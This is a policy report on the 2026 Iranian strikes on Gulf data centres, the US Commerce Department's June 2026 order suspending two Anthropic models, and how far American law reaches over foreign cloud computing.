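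On 23 March Amazon confirmed a new disruption at its data centres in Bahrain and blamed drone activity in the area, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*. On 1 April an Iranian strike started a fire at the premises of a company in Bahrain that the interior ministry didn't name. Pattanaik (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* that a source told the Financial Times the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cites the same newspaper for a slightly different version, in which the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages AWS systems in the country.

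The damage lasted far longer than the first outages. Pingoru, a site that monitors cloud services, marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April. But in an update on 30 April, AWS still expected recovery to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a status page from MongoDB, a database company that uses AWS.

In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

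By 19 March the strikes had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, according to figures Semafor took from the research firm DC Byte. The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities, and no frontier developer is known to have lost a training run. Reports from the Emirates need some caution, since DW says the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that the authorities there repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones.

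### Why Iran said it attacked

Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the strikes, also cited Amazon's support for the American military.

The American military uses AWS. Kahn reports that its uses include running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but that nobody has established whether the strikes affected any military computing. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. CSIS says the AWS infrastructure that served Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these buildings.

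RUSI suggests other motives that did not require such knowledge. Damage to a famous American company would hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and might unsettle the US stock market. Failed payments would also make ordinary people feel the war. On that view, the strikes were mostly a message to countries and companies that support the American military.

Iran then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the Emirates, Qatar and Israel, according to CSIS. On 3 April a general in the Revolutionary Guards released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE and threatened to destroy it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. This was the first time the Guards had singled out a particular installation in this way, according to The Next Web (2026).

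Legal authority over the sites did little to help the Gulf governments. They could have sent inspectors into the Amazon buildings, but cloud companies don't publish which customers use which site, and customers can move their work between countries quickly. According to CSIS, Washington also didn't meaningfully consult Gulf governments before it went to war.

CSIS says Gulf officials now ask whether their closeness to Washington protected them or made them a target. It argues that Iran hit the Emirates harder than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait because the Emirates had closer ties to the United States and Israel. That is plausible, but Iran had several reasons for choosing its targets, and comparing four countries can't show how much each reason mattered.

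### Is the Gulf still a sound place to build?

Brookings takes the strikes as a warning to the United States. An attacker can stop a large cluster by hitting its cooling equipment, transformers or generators, without touching the chips. Jammers, interceptors and stronger walls are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones. A host country that promises to respect a company's property still can't guarantee that a third country won't bomb it. Brookings also sees a risk that Washington could end up with new military commitments to defend computing it has come to depend on.

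RUSI is more concerned with the countries that use the cloud. Many governments want their data stored at home so that foreigners can't reach it. When the strikes came, AWS told customers to move their data out of the region, and those with copies abroad were much better off. A strict rule keeping data in the country could therefore have increased the losses.

The main reply comes from Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, published by the Middle East Institute. Soliman argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors away and failed. Gulf governments still have money they can commit for decades, their energy is still cheap, and the region is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A request from South Asia to the Gulf and back takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 for the American east coast.

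Soliman also thinks the sites can be defended. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones during the war, and defences had intercepted roughly 95% of them, with 150 missiles and 253 drones getting through.

This rate would not reliably protect a data centre. If each drone has a 95% chance of being stopped, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 20 at one site has a 64% chance of landing at least one. A few hits put much of Amazon's Gulf business out of action for more than six months. A defender would need a much higher rate, or a building that can keep working after a hit.

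The economic case is also better for inference than for training, because training gains nothing from being close to users. Cheap energy helps less than Soliman implies, since Lokshin's World Bank comparison found that hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of compute. The Gulf's money is probably its biggest attraction for frontier developers, but Gulf funds can also spend it on data centres in America or Europe, as G42 already does.

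Events since the strikes partly support both sides. Construction in Abu Dhabi continued, and the Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar. But OpenAI had not signed its lease by September, and Atalan reports that Gulf customers asked Indian companies about capacity of up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. Atalan expected delays and more backup sites abroad, rather than a retreat from the Gulf.

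Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the Emirati government was also revising the design of the 5-gigawatt campus. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with more protection against air attack. The rest would probably go to several sites around the country, some of them underground, and facilities for the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

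Soliman had recommended spreading sites out in this way. It should make the country's computing harder to destroy, but it could make the project less useful for frontier training, which needs many chips in one place. Several sites would suit inference better.

The threat remains. Bahrain intercepted further Iranian attacks in November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bahrain, Kuwait Intercept Iranian Aerial Attacks* (2026). Later that month the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, claimed attacks on Riyadh airport and a Saudi oil refinery, according to The Irish Times' *Houthis claim attacks on Riyadh airport and energy sites in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

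Soliman is right that the strikes did not stop Gulf governments from building. The strikes may have deterred the foreign companies that would use the data centres, as OpenAI's hesitation suggests, but this is less clear. The Gulf still looks like a reasonable place to serve nearby users who keep backups elsewhere. Putting a frontier training cluster there is harder to justify, because a developer could build one almost anywhere with enough power.

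### The danger to people nearby

Under the laws of war, an army may attack a data centre that the enemy's military runs, but not one that serves only civilians. Many cloud sites may serve both military and civilian users. RUSI explains that an attacker may lawfully strike such a site only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, which includes lost data and failures in other essential services. RUSI doubts that even proof of American or Israeli military use would necessarily have justified the harm from the Iranian strikes.

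An attacker who can't tell whether an army rents computers in a data centre may guess, or may not care. People who live nearby can't find out either, and they have no say in the decision.

Air defence can itself endanger a city, because wreckage from intercepted drones can fall on it. In Dubai, shrapnel from an interception damaged an Oracle building, according to Atalan. Interceptors that guard a data centre are also unavailable to protect homes. Soliman asks whether governments should defend a data centre as they would a hospital or as they would a military base, and notes that defending single sites is usually cheaper than defending a whole country.

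*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes building the largest AI data centres far from where people live. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a country close to building a superintelligence would frighten its rivals, who might sabotage the project rather than let that country gain a decisive advantage. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to physical strikes on data centres. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer civilians and be less likely to start a wider war.

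Iran, by contrast, was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it hit ordinary cloud sites rather than a project to build superintelligence. But the reasoning about distance from cities applies to both cases, since a fire or a stray drone does less harm in a desert than in a city.

An attacker may be more willing to strike a remote site, where few civilians would die. That suits the three authors, who want the threat of sabotage to be believable, but it is bad for the host and the people who work there. A site outside a city can also still be close to a military target. The Abu Dhabi campus is on the city's outskirts, near an air base that Iran attacked during the war.

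The Emirati idea of putting military data inside mountains could also help if it separated military computing from the sites that banks and hospitals use, because an enemy would then have less excuse to hit those sites. But moving the data centres would not have helped the people who lost access to their banks and payment apps in March, because those services would have failed wherever the damaged machines stood.

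## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and most users didn't get access again until July. The order applied to the company rather than to any data centre, so foreign customers lost the models wherever the servers were.

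### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5 went on general release with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

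The think tank CEPA points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and their report reached the US government.

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to the two models without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's older models stayed available.

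The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts.

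### How access came back

Anthropic and the government then held daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable, but on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex to a second letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts the group of partners at more than 100 companies and institutions.

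The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing may have waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June, and when it announced on 1 July that both models were back, it gave no separate date for foreign partners.

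### What an "is-informed" letter does

Most export controls are public rules that apply to every seller. In an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, and nobody outside the government can comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Broader public rules often follow these letters.

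These letters can also bypass the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter hadn't gone through that review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide to the case, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

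- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

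The second provision gave the government a reasonable starting point, since a model that can break into computers would interest a hostile intelligence service. But Lutnick used it to restrict everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a Canadian nurse needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

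### Why remote access had not counted as an export

Foreign users of Fable 5 never received the model itself. They sent requests over the internet, and Anthropic's software sent back answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the underlying technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

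The restriction on foreigners inside the United States depended on another rule, the "deemed export" rule. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model is probably not a release, because the user never sees its weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

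The government's best reply is probably that foreigners could use access for distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow export of the technology. The Harvard essay disputes this by pointing to how the regulations treat ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving a foreigner the program still isn't a deemed export.

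Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control.

| What counts as the export | How well export law fits | Who would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with them, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item | Foreigners who could receive such answers |
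| Any use of the model | Poorly, because officials had treated remote use as a service | Every foreign user |

The order appears to have covered all three. Rozenshtein called its legal basis plausible on 15 June, before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written after Bloomberg published the text, expresses more doubt. The June order named only two models, but it was a much larger claim of power because even the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights had not restricted ordinary use.

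Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, challenged that claim in court. It relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that losing the models threatened the company's survival.

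The government lifted the controls a week later, and there is no public sign that the court has ruled since. Judges often decline to rule once the challenged order has ended, so this case may never settle whether access to a model is an export. Until a court or Congress resolves that question, BIS can send another company the same kind of letter.

### Why server location gave foreign users no protection

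The table below shows how the order applied to different users of Fable 5.

| User | Did the order restrict access? | Did the user lose access? |
|---|---|---|
| French citizen in Paris, using a server in Virginia | Yes | Yes |
| French citizen in Paris, using a server in France | Yes | Yes |
| French citizen in California on a temporary visa | Yes | Yes |
| French citizen in California with permanent residence | No | Yes |
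| US citizen in California | No | Yes |

The server's location makes no difference in any row. The United States could enforce the order because Anthropic is based there and couldn't ignore a threat of criminal penalties.

A foreign government would have struggled to keep the service running. It could have ordered a local data centre to leave the machines on, but Anthropic still controlled the weights, the software and the customers' accounts. Many customers used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also American companies.

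An order like this works only on closed models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the letter three days later would have achieved very little. Anyone could also have removed the safeguards, which is a good reason not to publish the weights of such a model.

Hosting computing might still help a country in a negotiation. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that Washington would think harder about cutting Europe off if American developers depended on European data centres and customers. Developers need the capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computing. But this influence works only if it discourages Washington from sending the letter, because it gives foreign users no legal right to the model afterwards.

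### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check each user's nationality in real time. An email address or payment card doesn't show whether someone is a citizen, and the order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

Checking individual accounts would not have been enough either. Many companies build models into their own software, where one account may serve thousands of employees and an automated program may send the requests. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers to look for any internal tool through which a foreign employee might reach the models indirectly.

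AI Frontiers suggests that the government may have wanted to stop Americans from using Fable 5 too, and used export law because it was the tool available. Congress has given no agency a general power to block the domestic release of an AI model. The suggestion fits Sacks's account, since a request to withdraw the model would have affected everyone. But the government hasn't confirmed this motive, and officials may not have realised how hard it would be to separate users by nationality.

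The 26 June exemption avoided the problem by naming organisations and giving all their employees access. If developers start verifying nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access, and Americans would then have much less reason to object.

### The effect on defenders abroad

Software defenders want to find flaws before attackers do, so models that are good at hacking are useful to both. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two Anthropic models while it was evaluating them. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this gave Britain no say in the shutdown.

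According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only in early June. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, quoted one security researcher as saying that if national defence was the goal, "this just scored an own goal against us".

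It is hard to tell how much damage the shutdown did. AI Frontiers expected little short-term harm to Europe, because most businesses could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or another adequate model. Organisations using Mythos 5 had a bigger problem because they couldn't fully replace it. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Still, no cyberattack is publicly known to have succeeded because defenders lost the models for a few weeks. The more lasting harm may be that foreign security teams now hesitate to rely on a tool they could suddenly lose.

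### What allied governments said and what they did

Many of the angriest responses came from politicians outside government. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Gabriel Attal, another former prime minister and a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. These statements show the political mood in France, but they didn't commit the French government to anything.

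| | Public response | Action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| **France** | Presidential candidates and former ministers called for independence from American AI | In June the domestic intelligence agency announced it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French one |
| **Canada** | Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the shutdown before the G7 summit as a warning about relying on American technology | No spending publicly linked to the order |
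| **European Commission** | Its president had already said, on 3 June, that Europe couldn't afford to depend on others for vital technology | A July plan to improve Europe's ability to test models and to arrange secure access to them |
| **United Kingdom** | AI minister Kanishka Narayan called AI capability the central question for national defence | No spending publicly linked to the order |

The order probably caused few of these actions. Replacing Palantir takes long preparation, so French officials had very likely chosen to do it before 12 June. The Commission proposed its main package on technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the letter. In it, the Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but it hadn't confirmed the source of the money. Only about 10% of cloud contracts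 would have to meet the package's strong standard for European control.

The July plan came after the shutdown and deals directly with access to models, but it is only a plan. No European data centre or model is publicly known to exist because of the June order.

More data centres would not have solved the problem these governments complained about, because Europe could triple its capacity and still lose access to an American model within hours. To prevent that, it would need a comparable model from a developer the US government can't command, or an agreement the US government would keep. Mistral, the French company several politicians named as the alternative, makes models that lag behind the American ones.

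### Did the order make anyone safer?

The case for the order is that it produced results quickly. The government identified a possible danger in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic took it offline the same day. During the shutdown the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Few governments could get these concessions from a frontier developer in less than three weeks.

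Anthropic had also made the government's concern easier to believe. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had described its first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. If officials took that seriously, a report that somebody could get past Fable 5's safeguards was a good reason to act.

But the safety gain may have been small. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that each could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. The government didn't restrict any of them. The company also says government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the shutdown led to only a modest improvement. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

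Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government hasn't published any evidence of its own. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. Unless the government publishes that evaluation, outsiders can't judge whether officials found a serious threat or overreacted to a minor one.

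Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had asked for this information during the shutdown. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. Without the answers, a developer can't tell in advance whether its next model is acceptable.

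The order was also broader than the problem required. The weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the government restricted Mythos 5 as well, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards. It could have suspended Fable 5 alone and let the defenders keep using Mythos 5. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the weakness. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd to keep Britons from using the models while allowing advanced chips to go to China.

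Some critics saw the order as retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of Claude. That dispute is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a motive. The law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He is probably right, since Americans lost the models too. European governments still have to plan for losing access, whatever the motive.

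The strongest reason to accept compulsion would be that Anthropic had refused a reasonable request to fix the problem. If Sacks is right that it did, a purely voluntary system had already failed. If Anthropic is right that it received only a vague verbal warning, officials could probably have obtained the same classifier by sending the evidence and setting a deadline. Either way, the episode is much stronger evidence of American control over the company than of a gain in safety.

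### Government review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order expressly ruled out creating a licensing requirement.

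The Anthropic case changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

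The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both criticize the result as a licensing system in all but name. The administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

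Reviewing a model before release is better than acting three days afterwards, because no hospital or company depends on it yet. Testers can also tell the developer about a weakness while there is time to fix it. But Fable 5 had gone through a government review before its release, so review alone doesn't prevent a later shutdown. And if the review criteria are secret, a government can favour one company over another without anyone noticing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic has also asked for a proper law that gives the government power to block unsafe releases.

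The reviews apply to American developers wherever they put their servers, but Washington has no similar power over Mistral or Chinese developers. Foreign users must also wait for the outcome, and their own governments have no formal role in the decision. An ally can negotiate access with a developer, as the EU did for ENISA, but the developer can provide it only as long as the US government allows it.

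## Data centres abroad run by American companies

The order to Anthropic cut off foreign users through the company that served them. American law can reach data centres in other countries in the same way, because American companies run many of them. A country that hosts one gains authority over the building and its staff, but the United States keeps its authority over the company, which can usually retrieve data, change software and close accounts remotely.

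### The emails in Dublin

In 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking served a warrant on Microsoft for the contents of a customer's email account. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but not the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The company argued that American law didn't apply overseas (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*).

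A trial court held Microsoft in contempt, but an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. According to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the appeals court reasoned that Microsoft would have had to collect the emails in Ireland and bring them to the United States, and that Congress had not meant the law behind the warrant to apply abroad.

Congress changed the law in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had been right.

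The same procedure would probably cover conversations with an AI model. Suppose American agents want a suspect's chats from a data centre near Paris that an American company runs. They persuade an American judge that the chats are likely to contain evidence of a crime, obtain a warrant, and serve it on the company in the United States. An employee there retrieves the chats over the company's network. The agents don't have to enter France or get a French judge's approval. The company can object that French law forbids the disclosure, but if it loses and still refuses, the American court can punish it.

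Other governments claim similar powers. A 2023 European Union regulation allows an authority in one member state to order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data is stored.

### What Microsoft could promise France

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data on French citizens that Microsoft holds for schools, town halls and other public bodies. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass that data to American authorities without French permission. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he replied, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

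Carniaux also said that Microsoft resists requests that are not well founded, and that its published reports showed no European company affected in recent years. His testimony confirmed a legal duty but gave no evidence that Microsoft had handed over any French public data.

At a French National Assembly inquiry in May 2026, a member repeatedly asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether they would have to hand over data once every appeal had failed (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Microsoft's representative said that legal and technical obstacles made disclosure almost impossible, and Amazon's said the situation had never arisen. Google's said that the company obeys judges in every country where it operates.

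Microsoft reported one disclosure of a private company's data in three years and none of a public administration's. Outsiders can't check such counts, and the inquiry's chairman doubted that they could be complete, because some American intelligence requests are secret. Google said it could publish only broad ranges for these requests, such as 0 to 500.

### The International Criminal Court's email

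American sanctions can stop a service altogether, which is a different power from reading its data. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. *Life under sanctions* cites an Associated Press report from May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

The dispute is over who disconnected him. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision, not Microsoft. The company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction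 evidence*. It still maintains that the court decides which of its users have access.

The account was almost certainly closed because of the American sanctions, whoever closed it. A local server would not have prevented this, and it would not have helped with the order to Anthropic either.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it, according to Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*. But American IT companies may be largely exempt. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state media report based on a Dutch newspaper, describes a US Treasury licence issued the same day that lets them keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. If the report is right,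 the court's systems can keep running, but only for as long as the Treasury allows it.

The court had already decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. The Russian technology publication CNews reports in *Больше никакой Америки* (2026) that in September 2026 the court resolved to give up every IT system owned by a company under American jurisdiction. Switching to European suppliers doesn't fully solve the problem. CNews also reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email provider, dropped its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions. A European company that needs American banks, customers or software can't easily ignore that threat.

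### How much foreign computing American companies run

In 2024, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centres or supercomputers. They reviewed the results by hand and used other searches where Perplexity found nothing clear. Their final sample covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

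The table shows which companies operate the projects. The study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, which most projects don't disclose.

| Operator | All projects, by number | All projects, by investment | AI projects, by number | AI projects, by investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American** | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| **Chinese** | 8% | 5% | 6% | About 0% |
| **Domestic (outside China)** | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
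| **Other foreign** | 12% | About 0% | 1% | About 0% |
| **Not identified** | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the investment because they include the most expensive ones. These shares are uncertain because some operators are unidentified. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75% of investment, both overall and in AI. Their higher share of AI investment when all projects are counted may therefore only mean that the operators of AI projects are identified more often. However, American companies do run a larger share of the AI projects with a known operator, 52% compared with about 38% overall.

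Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements and much of the recent construction. The sample also covers China poorly. Money is an imperfect measure of computing, since the same sum buys more where construction is cheap.

Richardson and colleagues combine their results with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share that American law could reach to about 76%. With Epoch AI's newer figures for each country's share of AI compute, American law could reach about 81% of that compute, if American companies run half of the AI compute outside the United States and China.

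A domestic operator doesn't remove American influence, because the chip supplier still has power. An American company had designed the chips in every AI project for which the study found information on them.

### What an operator can do for a government

Data centre operators can act on chips already installed, whereas export controls work mainly through future sales. In 2024 the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim and others proposed that governments have operators keep records, verify what AI companies tell regulators, and enforce rules.

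| What the operator does | Use in enforcing AI safety rules | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Records how many chips each customer uses, and for how long | Reveals a large training run that a developer hasn't reported | Shows a foreign rival's capacity |
| Checks who the customer is | Tells a regulator which developer is responsible | Finds companies under sanctions or export controls |
| Hands over stored data | Helps investigate a particular misuse | Surveillance and ordinary criminal cases |
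| Cuts off access | Stops a developer that defies a safety order | Enforces sanctions |

Usage records would help most with safety across borders, because frontier training occupies thousands of chips for weeks and an operator can notice it from total usage without reading anybody's data. Identity checks also help with safety, but their main use now is probably export control, since the November 2026 rule on renting chips gives operators a strong reason to look for Chinese customers. Handing over stored data mainly serves surveillance and police work. Whether cutting off access makes anyone safer depends on the reason, since it can be used against a war crimes prosecutor as well as a reckless developer.

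Data centre operators can't oversee AI developers on their own. Their records show how much computing a developer used, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A developer could also split its work among several operators, who would notice only if they pooled their records. Google both develops frontier models and runs data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

Some data centre operators are only landlords. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) counts 348 working sites in Britain, 65% of them "colocation" sites, where tenants typically install their own machines. The landlord can cut the power but usually can't see what the machines are computing.

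Without a federal licence for frontier AI training, the United States would for now use American data centre operators mainly to enforce sanctions, export controls and warrants. Richardson and colleagues expect that it would need to negotiate with host countries before using them more widely. A host country could ask in return for the same records the United States seeks from operators.

### What the host country gains

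Hosting gives a government some power over an American company. Google told the National Assembly that it receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers about 80% of them. It has offices, staff and customers in France, so it can't simply ignore a French judge.

A country that hosts a data centre doesn't automatically get to use its computing. Alderson, in *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?*, a blog post about Britain, points out that an American company's data centre in Slough serves customers all over the world. Parliament could pass a law making a private owner put British users first, though this might deter the next investor, so Alderson goes too far in saying the government couldn't do it. Alderson also offers a more practical option, which is for a government that needs guaranteed computing to reserve it by contract, in whichever country the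 machines are. Even then, the supplier might have to break the contract if the US government ordered it to.

### Encryption keys that the customer holds

If a customer encrypts its data and keeps the key on its own premises, an American warrant served on the cloud company produces only unreadable files. Microsoft told the National Assembly that it couldn't supply usable data in such cases, and Amazon said it designs its servers so that its own staff can't access customers' data, but both companies were describing their own products.

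AI makes encryption harder to use, because a model normally can't answer a question until a chip decrypts it. "Confidential computing" addresses this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the chip. The customer's system releases the key after the chip proves which software it is running. The customer must still trust the chip's designer, which is usually American, and whoever writes the security updates.

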